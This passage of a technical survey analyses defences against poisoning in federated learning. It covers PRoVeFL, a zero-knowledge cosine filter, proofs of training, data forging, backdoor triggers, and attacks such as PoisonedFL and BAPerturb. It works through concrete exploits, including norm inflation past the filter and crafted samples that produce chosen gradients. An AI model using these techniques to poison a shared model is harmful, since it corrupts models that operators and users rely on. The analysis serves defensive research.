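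Their choice of the average length as the bound is questionable. Only updates shorter than the average pass, so the servers drop at least one client in every round, even if all are honest. The average is also easy to manipulate. Suppose eight honest clients send updates of length 1, a decoy sends one of 83 and its accomplice one of 9. The average is 10, so the servers drop the decoy and accept the accomplice. The accomplice then contributes 9/9 = 1 to the average of the nine accepted updates, while the eight honest clients together contribute at most 8/9. Using the median length, which is 1, as the bound would stop the accomplice. Jiang and colleagues mention that earlier work recommended the median, but leave the choice of bound to other research.

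### PRoVeFL: comparing encrypted updates

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) applies more elaborate rules to updates that the servers cannot read. It supports norm bounds, Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, which weights each update by its similarity to one that the servers compute from a small clean dataset.

Each server receives an encrypted part of every update, multiplied by a secret random number $r$. The servers compute the differences or distances that the rule needs and decrypt only these masked results. If two clients' values for a parameter differ by 3, for example, the servers see $3r$. They can then see which value is larger, which is enough for sorting. A client that colludes with a server could divide a masked value by its own true value and recover $r$, so the servers also add random amounts that are too small to change the order.

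Clients publish commitments to their parameters, and each server uses these to check the others' results. If a check fails, an honest server does not take part in decryption, so one honest server is enough to stop a false result.

The overhead depends on the rule. With 200 clients, 100,000 parameters and two servers, a norm bound requires 5 megabytes of communication, while Krum requires 26 gigabytes because it compares every pair of clients. In a comparison using a model with 818,000 parameters, PRoVeFL took about 1 second and RoFL took 4,742 seconds. Jiang and colleagues measured over 28,000 seconds for RoFL at the same model size, so times from different papers are only roughly comparable.

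In tests on an image classifier, accuracy was about 90% without an attack and fell only slightly when 40% of clients were malicious. One of the two attacks was a backdoor, which is unlikely to show up in accuracy figures.

The commitments could also reveal the updates that the encryption is meant to hide. A client commits to a parameter $u$ by publishing $g^u$ for a public $g$, without adding a random number as a Pedersen commitment would. Zhu and colleagues warn against this form because the parameters in an update are small numbers. With 16-bit encodings, an observer can find each one by trying 65,536 candidates, as with plain digests. Kasyap and colleagues' privacy proof assumes that $u$ is hard to compute from $g^u$, but it is easy to compute for encodings this short.

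### Filtering by direction, with a proof of every step

Lesaignoux and colleagues restrict the direction of an update instead of its length. The aggregator in their protocol sees every update, so the purpose of the cryptography is to let everyone else verify the filtering. A round works as follows:

1. Client $i$ divides its update by its norm $\ell_i$, which leaves a vector $w_i$ of length 1. It scales the entries up by a fixed power of two and rounds them to whole numbers.
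2. It publishes a Pedersen commitment to each entry of $w_i$ and another to $\ell_i$, on a bulletin board from which nobody can delete anything. It sends the openings to the aggregator.
3. The aggregator checks that $w_i$ has the right length. In an optional extension, the client proves this itself, so that a colluding aggregator cannot let a malformed vector through.
4. The aggregator adds up all the vectors to get a reference direction $\bar{w}$, and computes each client's cosine similarity to it. The similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
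5. It keeps the clients whose similarity is at least a public threshold $T$. For each client it commits to a bit $\delta_i$, which is 1 if the client stays in and 0 if not.
6. It restores the original lengths and publishes the average of the updates it kept:

$$\frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, \ell_i\, w_i}{\sum_i \delta_i}.$$

The aggregator's zero-knowledge proofs cover the last three steps and do not reveal which clients it dropped, or how many.

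Cosine similarity normally involves a division and square roots, which are awkward to prove. Since $w_i$ has length 1, the aggregator can instead prove that

$$\langle \bar{w}, w_i \rangle^2 \ge T^2\, \|\bar{w}\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar{w}, w_i \rangle \ge 0.$$

Suppose three honest clients have the directions (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and an attacker sends (−1, 0). The sum is (1.6, 0), and the similarities to it are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and −1. A threshold of 0.6 excludes only the attacker, which passes the first condition because squaring removes the minus sign, but fails the second.

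For 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate that the aggregator needs 108 seconds to produce the proofs and a verifier 9 seconds to check them. For 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the estimates are 30 minutes for the aggregator and 14 minutes for the verifier. At that size, the optional proofs of length take another 28 minutes to verify.

### How well the filter worked

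The experiments covered handwritten characters, an artificial table and the sentiment of tweets, with between 10% and 40% of the clients malicious. They used a fixed threshold and six attacks, none of them a backdoor. One was label flipping, and the other five crafted the update directly:

- LIE adds a small deviation to the average update.
- STATOPT pushes against the average direction.
- Mimic copies an honest client's update so that this client counts several times.
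- Min-max and Min-sum move as far from the average as they can while staying within a limit on their distances to other updates.

On the handwritten characters, the filter classified every client correctly under five of the attacks. Under Min-sum, it classified about 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious, and about 81%, or all but about six of the 30 clients, when 40% were. Its results on the other datasets were somewhat weaker under several attacks. On the tweets, for example, it classified about 95% of clients correctly under label flipping and at least 80% under STATOPT.

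The perfect score under Mimic is hard to explain. If the attackers send exact copies of an honest client's update, the filter can't distinguish the copies from the original, so it must accept or reject them all and misclassify at least one client. The copies may have been inexact, for instance because the attackers used an earlier update.

The table shows the average loss of accuracy compared with FedAvg without an attack. A loss of 0.02 means two percentage points.

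| Method | Characters | Tweets | Artificial table | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesaignoux and colleagues' filter | 0.0188 | 0.0299 | 0.0315 | 0.0267 |
| FLAegis | 0.0115 | 0.0171 | 0.0261 | 0.0182 |
| Median | 0.039 | 0.0213 | 0.0241 | 0.0282 |
| Krum | 0.0303 | 0.0473 | 0.0467 | 0.0414 |

The median's figure for characters can be calculated from its mean and its other two results. FLAegis, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, uses steps that would be impractical to prove in zero knowledge. The new filter loses about 0.85 percentage points more than FLAegis on average, which is a modest sacrifice for public verification.

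The filter's advantage over the median is only 0.15 percentage points and comes entirely from the handwritten character dataset. The median did better on the other two. The results therefore show that a filter simple enough to prove can perform about as well as the median, but not that it is more robust.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Lesaignoux and colleagues prove that an aggregator has only a negligible chance of passing verification with a result that differs from what the published rule produces when applied to all the valid submissions of that round. The aggregator therefore cannot leave out a client's submission, replace it, miscalculate a similarity or ignore the threshold without failing verification. The theorem assumes that the cryptography is secure, that each client can submit only once per round, and that the list of submissions is final. It also requires either the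 optional proofs of length or an aggregator that does not help clients submit malformed vectors.

The theorem covers the aggregator's computation on the submissions, not where they came from, so it would hold even if every client had sent random noise. The evidence on whether the filter removes poisoned updates comes from the experiments.

The protocol also does not effectively limit the length of an update. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the optional proof covers only $w_i$, whose length is 1 by construction. The last step multiplies $w_i$ by the committed norm $\ell_i$, which must lie in a public range of whole numbers. That range is meant to prevent wrap-around, and the protocol does not tie it to the length of an ordinary update.

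An attacker can exploit this by sending an update with an acceptable direction and a very large norm. Suppose the three honest clients above have updates of norm 1, and the attacker sends the direction (0.8, 0.6) with $\ell_i = 1{,}000$. Its similarity is 0.89, so it passes. The average is about (201, 150) instead of (0.87, 0), and all the proofs are valid. The aggregator can see the suspicious norm, but its own proof fails if it drops the client without a rule that allows it to. None of the six attacks in the experiments combines a typical direction with an exaggerated norm.

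If each client also proves that $\ell_i \le B$, the bound $fB/n$ applies again. With $B = 2$, the attacker in this example could contribute at most 0.5 to the average. This takes only one more range proof per client, because $\ell_i$ is a single number however many parameters the model has.

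## Whether tying updates to committed data weakens an attacker

Unlike a norm bound, a proof of training also restricts an update's direction, because the client can send only what training on its committed dataset produces. How much this limits an attacker depends on how many different updates some dataset could produce. If an attacker can find poisoned data that produces whatever update it wants, it can commit to that data and train on it faithfully, which turns its fake commitment attack into an honest one. The proofs would then hardly hinder attackers, but honest clients would still spend minutes or hours on them.

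### One sample that produces a chosen gradient

Linear regression is the simplest case. The model predicts $w \cdot x$ for a sample with features $x$ and label $y$. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_w\, \tfrac{1}{2}(w\cdot x - y)^2 = (w \cdot x - y)\,x .$$

Suppose the current model is $w = (1, 2)$ and the attacker wants to submit the gradient $(3, -1)$. It uses the sample $x = (3, -1)$ with label $y = 0$. The prediction is $3 - 2 = 1$ and the error is 1, so the gradient is $(3, -1)$. For any target $g$, the attacker can set $x = g$ and $y = w \cdot g - 1$, so that the error is 1 and the gradient equals $g$.

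If the client must also prove that every feature lies between −1 and 1 and every label between 0 and 1, a sample along the same direction has the form $x = c\,(3, -1)$, with $c$ between −1/3 and 1/3. The model predicts $c$ for this sample, so the gradient is $c(c-y)$ times the target. The best permitted choice is $c = -1/3$ with $y = 1$, which gives 4/9 of the target, or $(4/3, -4/9)$.

Using more samples does not help the attacker reach the target if the client averages their gradients. Every permitted sample has a gradient $(g_1, g_2)$ with $g_1 - 3g_2 \le 8/3$, and an average of such gradients satisfies the same inequality. The target has $g_1 - 3g_2 = 6$, so the average can reach at most 4/9 of the target's value.

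In this example, a proof of training restricts the attacker only if it includes a range check. Even then, the check just slows the attacker, who can continue the attack over several rounds or, if nobody verifies dataset sizes, compensate by claiming about 2.25 times as many examples.

When the attacker commits also matters. Suppose the attacker is the only client and the learning rate is 0.1. After one step on the sample $(3, -1)$, the model is $(0.7, 2.1)$, which predicts 0 for that sample, so the error and the gradient are now both zero. An attacker that had to commit before training started must keep using that sample, while one that commits to new data in every round, after seeing the current model, can replace it.

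### Where data poisoning matches a free choice of gradient

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved a general version of the pessimistic result in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022). In their setting, every user trains a personal model, and a penalty ties the personal models to a shared one. They showed that an attacker that can only choose its dataset can bring the shared model as close as it wants to any target that an attacker free to send any gradients could reach. The reverse also holds.

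The theorem has four main conditions:

- Each user's loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The gradient attack converges, meaning that the gradients the attacker sends settle down to a fixed vector.
- A user who supplies enough honest data gets back the model that fits that data, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this local PAC\* learning, and they prove it for linear and logistic regression.

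The attack relies mainly on the last condition. The attacker works out which personal model would pull the shared model to the attacker's target, then labels many examples with that personal model. Training on those examples recovers the personal model, which then pulls the shared model to the target.

For linear regression, the attacker needs only one data point, built much like the one above, but its features grow in proportion to the number of users $N$ and its label grows with $N^2$. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that basic outlier detection could flag such a point, but that the attacker can instead use on the order of $N^2$ points of ordinary size. These points would pass a range check on the features, and the attack works because the paper's loss is summed over examples, which gives larger datasets more influence. An aggregator that relies on range checks therefore also has to limit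 the influence of large datasets.

They also tried the attack on handwritten digits, with a target model that labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. With a penalty that sets no limit on one user's pull, about 2,000 crafted examples were effective against 60,000 honest ones. When they changed the penalty so that no user's gradient could exceed a fixed length, the underlying gradient attack failed.

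The theorem does not cover deep networks. Swapping two neurons does not change what a network computes, so a unique set of parameters cannot be recovered from the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the result still essentially applies when users train only the last layer of a network, provided the attacker can generate inputs with any internal representation it needs.

### Neural networks: valid images, but new ones at every step

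Whether data poisoning can do as much damage to a whole neural network is an empirical question. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) searches for images whose gradients resemble a given malicious gradient. Such images may not exist. An image in CIFAR-10, the dataset used in the paper, has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so no image can produce most of the possible gradients.

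The search nevertheless succeeded in one important case, ordinary gradient descent with plain averaging. Poisoned images making up 1% of each batch caused training to collapse in three of four runs, and every image was a valid picture file. The images imitated LIE, the attack that adds a small deviation to the average honest gradient. With 5% poison, they also got past Multi-Krum.

In other cases the restriction to data protected the model well. Two other attacks, one that reverses the honest gradient and one that stalls training, cut accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, when the attacker sent gradients directly. When turned into images at the same 1% share, they slowed training slightly at most. The optimiser mattered even more. With Adam, which rescales each step, all three attacks still reduced the model to guessing when sent as gradients, but they did less damage as images. At 20%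 poison, the best validation accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%, and the model took 17 to 34 epochs to reach it instead of 4.

Bouaziz and colleagues also varied which images the attacker could use. The attack was strongest when the images could contain any numbers, weaker when they had to contain valid pixel values, and weakest when each had to stay close to a real picture. This agrees with the two-parameter example, where the range check reduced the attacker's gradient by more than half.

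The attacker in this experiment uses the current model to craft new images at every training step. Bouaziz and colleagues chose this design to give both kinds of attacker the same opportunities. A client in OPFL could not do this, because it commits to all its batches before training. The result therefore shows what poisoned data can achieve when clients may make new commitments in every round, and it overstates what poisoned data can achieve when the dataset is fixed at the start.

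### When plain averaging beats robust rules

If an attacker can corrupt only its labels and must train on them as prescribed, the server may do best to simply average all clients' updates, with no defence. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved this for clients whose data differ enough, in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*.

Their analysis uses two quantities. The heterogeneity $\xi$ is the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. The disturbance $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that same average. An attacker that writes its own updates can make $A$ as large as it likes. An attacker that flips labels cannot. In softmax regression, the standard linear classifier, the gradient for class $k$ on a sample with features $a$ is

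$$(p_k - \mathbf{1}\{\text{label} = k\})\,a,$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class. A false label changes only the bracket, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the features limits the gradient.

When a fraction $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, the plain mean's error after long training is of order $\delta^2 A^2$. No algorithm that treats clients alike can guarantee better than order $\delta^2 \min\{A^2, \xi^2\}$. The mean is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when $A$ is at most of order $\xi$. The table gives the error after long training in that case as a multiple of $\xi^2$, omitting constant factors. Centered clipping and FABA are two other robust rules.

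| Rule | Error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| Centered clipping | $\delta$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9.0 |

Robust rules do worse than plain averaging here because they discard or shrink unusual updates, many of which are honest when clients' data differ greatly. Peng and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of which flipped its labels. Plain averaging gave the highest accuracy when each digit or image class belonged to a single client. When all clients drew from the same distribution, plain averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules in softmax regression. When clients' data differed mildly, FABA and a defence designed for label flipping did best.

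The theorem supports using proofs of training, because only something like a proof can restrict a client to this weaker attack. Without one, a "label poisoner" can still send a single update large enough to control a plain average. An aggregator that requires a proof and checks that the features are within range could consider averaging every client's update, including the one from the hospital with unusual patients.

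Two things count against the idea that tying updates to committed data weakens an attacker. First, the best possible error can still be large, and label flipping severely damaged FedAvg's accuracy on digits in the FedInv experiments. Second, the theorem concerns how well the model fits the honest data overall, which a backdoor hardly affects.

### A fixed dataset cannot react

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) compares the two attackers most directly. It proves that free updates can do more harm than poisoned data to a model's performance on unseen data, as experiments had repeatedly found. Earlier theory had found that the two do similar harm to how well the model fits the honest clients' training data.

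They measure stability, which is how much the model's loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. A model that depends heavily on individual examples may do much worse on new data than on its training data. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, they show that poisoned data worsens stability by a term of order $f/(n-f)$. Updates the attacker chooses freely worsen it by at least order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once a third of the clients are malicious. For 5 attackers among 15 clients, these terms are 0.5 and 1, and for 7 attackers they are 0.88 and 2.65, again ignoring constants.

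Tying updates to committed data weakens an attacker partly by limiting the values it can send. In the paper's construction, the model has one parameter, and each example is a number between $-C$ and $C$ that is also its own gradient. Of 15 clients, five honest ones send $C$, five honest ones send $-C$, and five are malicious. The honest average is 0. The aggregator uses SMEA, a robust rule that in this case averages the ten updates with the smallest spread. If the attackers send $2C$, the rule averages their updates with those of the honest clients at $C$, giving $1.5C$. If they have to train on permitted data, they can send at most $C$. The rule still drops half the honest clients, but the result falls to $C$.

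The other part of the reason is that a data poisoner is, in the words of Boudou and colleagues, "committed to a fixed dataset before the algorithm begins". A free attacker, by contrast, can watch the training and switch to a completely different update when it notices a change in one honest client's data.

The proof of a gap covers convex losses and cases where a large share of the clients, at least a third, are malicious. The gap also appeared with fewer attackers in a simulation with 15 clients, but it is not known whether the gap with fewer attackers is more than a constant factor.

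This result does not contradict the 2022 equivalence because, as Boudou and colleagues point out, the earlier proof covers only plain averaging, while theirs concerns robust rules. They also discuss a later equivalence for robust rules, in which honest clients draw fresh examples at every step instead of keeping one dataset. Together, the results favour commitments made once, before training. They also favour combining proofs of training and range checks with a robust algorithm, as Boudou and colleagues recommend.

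### Passing off a poisoned update as the product of clean data

An attacker might also look for clean data that produces its poisoned update, and commit to that instead of to poisoned data. This would be worse for the aggregator, because the attacker would then pass an inspection of the data as well as a proof of training.

In linear regression, different data can easily give the same gradient. At $w = (1, 2)$, the sample $(6, -2)$ with label 1.5 gives an error of 0.5 and a gradient of $(3, -1)$. The sample $(3, -1)$ with label 0 gives an error of 1 and the same gradient, so nobody could tell from the gradient which sample the client used.

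Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, called this kind of substitution forging. They considered a company that must delete a person's data from a model. The company could keep the model, replace the batches that contained the person's data with others that give nearly the same gradients, and present the altered log as evidence that it never used the data.

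Thudi and colleagues proved that suitable replacements exist when batches are large. The average gradient of $b$ random examples lies within $\varepsilon$ of the overall mean with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single example's gradient. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $b = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this lower bound is 90%. The average gradients of two independent batches are then both within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, with probability at least 81%. In tests on handwritten digits with batches of 1,000, they found replacements that changed the parameters by only about $10^{-6}$.

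Later work has made forging look much harder. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta and colleagues, gives conditions that rule out forgery at a given training step. Anyone can check these conditions efficiently on the model saved at that step, and all the checkpoints Baluta's team sampled met them. In a talk of the same name, Baluta compares such a step to a collision-resistant hash function, because no two training samples give the same update.

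Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, asked whether a verifier would mistake forging errors for ordinary rounding. When they honestly repeated training steps, on the same or different graphics processors, the results differed by at most about $10^{-6}$ at standard precision. When existing forging methods replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, they were 100 times larger. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced errors within the rounding error in that format, but not reliably throughout training.

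They also studied exact forgeries, which an attacker would need to pass a zero-knowledge proof with no tolerance. For a fully connected network and a batch of one example with an ordinary class label, they proved that no two different examples give the same gradient. Larger batches can have infinitely many exact forgeries when $db > d_1(d+b)$, where $d$ is the number of input features, $b$ is the batch size and $d_1$ is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. For digit images with 784 pixels, a network with 8 neurons in that layer meets this condition at a batch size of 32, while one with 100 needs a batch of at least 115.

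However, the constructed forgeries may not be valid images, because their pixel values can be out of range. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid forgeries is computationally infeasible, even for simple linear models. A range check is therefore useful here too, because it removes the forgeries that linear algebra finds easily.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a bound on how rare forgeries are. The volume of data points that reproduce a gradient to within $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this factor is $10^{-100}$. Random sampling will practically never find such a point, although a directed search might.

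All these studies consider a forger who imitates an ordinary gradient. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a zero-knowledge framework for proving deletion, likewise defines the forger's task as matching the gradient of a batch containing deleted data with a batch drawn from the remaining data. A poisoner has to match a gradient that honest data would not normally produce. Large batches help an ordinary forger but should hinder a poisoner, because they pull the average clean gradient towards the overall mean and away from the poisoned target. An attack like LIE, whose updates stay close to the honest average, would be the easiest to disguise.

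Binding commitments limit the forger further, because a client that commits before training cannot swap in new examples once it knows which update it wants to justify. But Thudi and colleagues warn that verifiable computation alone does not prevent forging, since the client can run the computation on the forged data. They suggest also controlling where data comes from.

### Order and other random choices

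A client that has committed to a dataset may still influence the result by choosing the order of the examples. For example, a model might have one parameter $w$, which starts at 0, and be trained with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.5. The committed data are two examples, $y = 0$ and $y = 10$. Faithful training on them can produce two different updates. If the client trains on 0 first, the model stays at 0 and then moves to 5. If it trains on 10 first, the model moves to 5 and then back to 2.5.

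Thudi and colleagues recount that an attacker who controls only the order of the training data can slow or stop training, or even teach a model behaviour that is absent from the data. Their own definition of a valid training log does not restrict the order, and they leave restricting it to future work.

One remedy is to derive the data order from a random seed. If the protocol computes that seed from the client's own commitment, the client can recompute the commitment with many different random numbers and publish the one that produces the order it prefers. The seed should therefore come from a source outside the client's control, after the client has committed. The same seed can also determine which neurons to switch off temporarily or how to crop an image.

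A client could still drop out of a round after seeing the seed if the resulting order isn't useful for its attack. If one order in 100 is useful, the client can skip rounds until it gets one. The aggregator can treat repeated absences as suspicious or make the client forfeit a deposit.

Taking a single gradient step on the whole dataset makes the order of the examples irrelevant, since the gradient is a sum over them, but it gives up the communication savings of FedAvg. The client can also still choose which genuine examples to include. A client with 600 correctly labelled digits could commit only to the 60 sevens among them, and neither a range check nor a proof of training would detect the omission.

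### An experiment for large models

The experiments above used small networks, and the theorems mostly cover convex losses. Bouaziz and colleagues say that the computing cost of their search kept them from larger models and datasets. For large models, a useful experiment would give three attackers the same goal, the same knowledge and the same computing budget:

- One sends any update it likes.
- One has to train as prescribed but can craft new data in every round, after seeing the current model.
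- One has to commit to its dataset before training, and a public seed then fixes the order.

All three attackers should face the same norm bound. Otherwise the free attacker might win just by sending longer updates, which an aggregator can prevent by much simpler means than a proof of training. The two attackers that use data should use only valid inputs. For a language model that means actual text, which an attacker cannot adjust in tiny steps the way it can adjust the brightness of a pixel. The test should use several local steps per round, and it should try both Adam and plain gradient descent because the choice of optimiser made such a difference on small networks. It should also cover backdoors, since the results on accuracy are little guide to them.

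Attackers can be compared by how many malicious clients each needs to do the same damage. Suppose the free attacker needs 10 clients out of 1,000, the one that crafts new data every round needs 12, and the one with a fixed dataset needs 60. Proofs of training would then add little protection if clients may commit in every round, but a good deal if they must commit at the start.

A failed attack would be harder to interpret than a successful one, because the search may have missed better data. Researchers should repeat the search with more computation and report how closely the gradients of the crafted data approach the malicious target. If the match keeps improving, restricting the attacker to data merely increases the computation the attack needs. A match that levels off well short of the target would be evidence that training cannot produce the malicious update from any data.

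## Whether poisoned data can be told from unusual honest data

A proof cannot detect poisoning by a client that commits truthfully to its poisoned data and trains on it as prescribed. The aggregator can only judge whether the data, or the update they produce, are too unusual to have come from an honest client. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a large organisation trains a spam filter on its users' mail, and hackers with ordinary accounts mark spam as legitimate.

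How well such a check can work depends on how much the honest clients differ from one another.

### A lower bound when honest clients differ

*Robust Distributed Learning* measures these differences by comparing gradients. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of honest client $i$, $\bar g$ the average over the $h$ honest clients, and $G$ and $B$ two constants such that, for every setting of the model,

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i} \|g_i - \bar g\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\bar g\|^2 .$$

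$G$ limits how much the honest clients' gradients disagree at the best model for the group, where $\bar g = 0$. $B$ allows the disagreement to grow as the model moves away from that point. Even simple regression needs this allowance. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and two honest clients have the gradients $\theta$ and 0. The average is $\theta/2$ and the variance is $\theta^2/4$. No constant bounds this variance for every $\theta$, but $G = 0$ and $B = 1$ fit it exactly.

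With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, an algorithm can guarantee a model whose loss on the honest clients' data is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\; G^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ measures how steeply the honest clients' loss curves upwards around its minimum. With 4 malicious clients among 20, the smallest error any algorithm can guarantee is $G^2/(24\mu)$ if $B = 0$, and three times as much if $B^2 = 2$. At $B^2 = 3$ the limit on $f/n$ is one fifth, so these 4 clients are already too many for any guarantee.

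The proof of the bound uses two groups of $f$ clients whose losses have different minimizers, while the other clients have nearly flat losses and hardly influence the result. One of the two groups is malicious but behaves exactly as honest clients with the same loss would, so the algorithm cannot identify the malicious group. A proof of training therefore wouldn't improve the bound, as long as some permitted dataset produces the malicious group's loss.

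### Moving the rejection threshold

An aggregator that wants to reject poisoned data has to decide how unusual a client's data can be before rejecting it. Suppose it gives each client a score, such as the distances FedCom and FedInv compute, and rejects every client above a threshold. Let the attackers' scores be normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Honest scores have mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 if the clients' data are similar and 2 if they are not.

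| Threshold | Honest clients excluded, similar data | Honest clients excluded, dissimilar data | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 84.1% |

An aggregator willing to exclude 2.3% of honest clients can set the threshold at 2 when data are similar, and it then misses 16% of attackers. When data are dissimilar, it has to raise the threshold to 4 and misses 84%. As in the silicosis example, the honest clients it excludes are those with the rarest data.

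LFighter, the defence against label flipping that Peng and colleagues tested, has the same weakness. It groups the clients' gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser clusters as probably poisoned. This works well only when clients' data are similar.

The table overstates how well the aggregator can detect poisoned data, because it is based on attackers that do not react to the threshold. An attacker that can estimate the threshold can poison its data more mildly and score just below it. The threshold then limits how strongly each attacker can poison the model, but catches only careless attackers.

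### Triggers that are ordinary features

Backdoors make the problem harder because a trigger can look natural. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The poisoned pictures were plausible and their unchanged labels were still correct, but a model trained on them tended to classify pictures with an added hat as cats.

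Some triggers exist without any attacker. A model trained on unmodified ImageNet data learns to answer "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball appears in a picture of something else. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found counterparts to most types of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data. Finding a working trigger in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted it.

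Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence must rely on an assumption about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can design an attack that violates it.

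One defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. It measures a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. The argument for the assumption is that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to prefer removing the planted one. Strength is a sensible basis for choosing which feature to remove, but it doesn't establish who put the feature there. Measuring it also requires access to the training examples, which a federated aggregator lacks.

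### Updates that look acceptable and still do harm

Two recent attacks show that an update can pass as honest and still ruin the model. Xie, Fang and Gong (2025) observed in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that earlier attacks often pushed the model one way in one round and back in the next, so much of their effect cancelled out. Their attack, PoisonedFL, keeps pushing in the same direction and adjusts its strength to avoid rejection. It needs no knowledge of the defence or of any honest client's data.

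The simulation had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, with a tenth of all clients taking part in each round. It covered plain averaging and eight defences on each of five datasets, for 45 combinations. The attack raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points, and in 29 combinations the final model was close to random guessing or worse.

The defences rejected many malicious updates. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, about 32% of them got past Multi-Krum and 44% got past FLAME, which clusters models by direction. These were enough for the attack to succeed because their effects added up. FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, classified every fake client as honest. The attack also defeated a norm bound set to the average length of the honest updates, which confirms that a bound on each round does not limit the damage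 over thousands of rounds.

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAPerturb, an attack developed by a different group from the one behind FedCom. BAPerturb targets the boundary between updates a defence accepts and those it rejects, looking for updates that stay on the accepted side but still misdirect the model's training over many rounds. The CIFAR-10 experiments simulated 1,000 clients, sampled 10% of them per round and ran for 2,000 rounds.

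On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error rate of 0.90, BAPerturb raised the error to 0.90 under seven of 13 aggregation rules and to between 0.46 and 0.85 under four others. The error stayed low under the remaining two, at 0.18 for FLAME and 0.20 for RoseAgg, a defence against colluding clients. But FLAME's error reached 0.77 under an older attack in the same comparison, and RoseAgg's reached 0.44 under another. None of the 13 rules withstood all seven attacks. The paper gives the share of malicious clients only as below half, so readers can infer little from its figures about how many an attacker would need.

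In both attacks, the attacker writes the updates directly, so they would fail a proof of training unless the attacker found data that produced the same updates. The attacks therefore don't show that an honest commitment attack could do this much damage. They do show that an update can resemble honest ones and still be harmful, which matters because an aggregator has only that resemblance to judge by once the proofs have passed.

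### The reply from production systems

Engineers who run federated learning have answered that real attackers are far weaker. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that Google's keyboard had about a billion installations. Research commonly assumes an attacker with 25% of the clients, which would mean controlling 250 million of those phones. They tested attackers with much smaller shares against plain averaging, and the table gives the model's accuracy.

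| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning did little harm, while model poisoning did more with a tenth as many compromised clients. This is a reason to tie each client's updates to its data. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective where up to a hundred organisations train together. They considered model poisoning unlikely there too, because contracts bind banks and hospitals, and professionals maintain their software. All these results concern untargeted attacks, so they don't show whether backdoor attacks would work.

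In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) updated the argument and included backdoors. They simulated 100 clients with differing data, devices and connections, made 1% to 10% of them malicious, and selected ten clients at random each round. Several backdoors that had looked reliable under ideal conditions became weak or unstable. One reached a high success rate on the Purchase dataset only when the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice.

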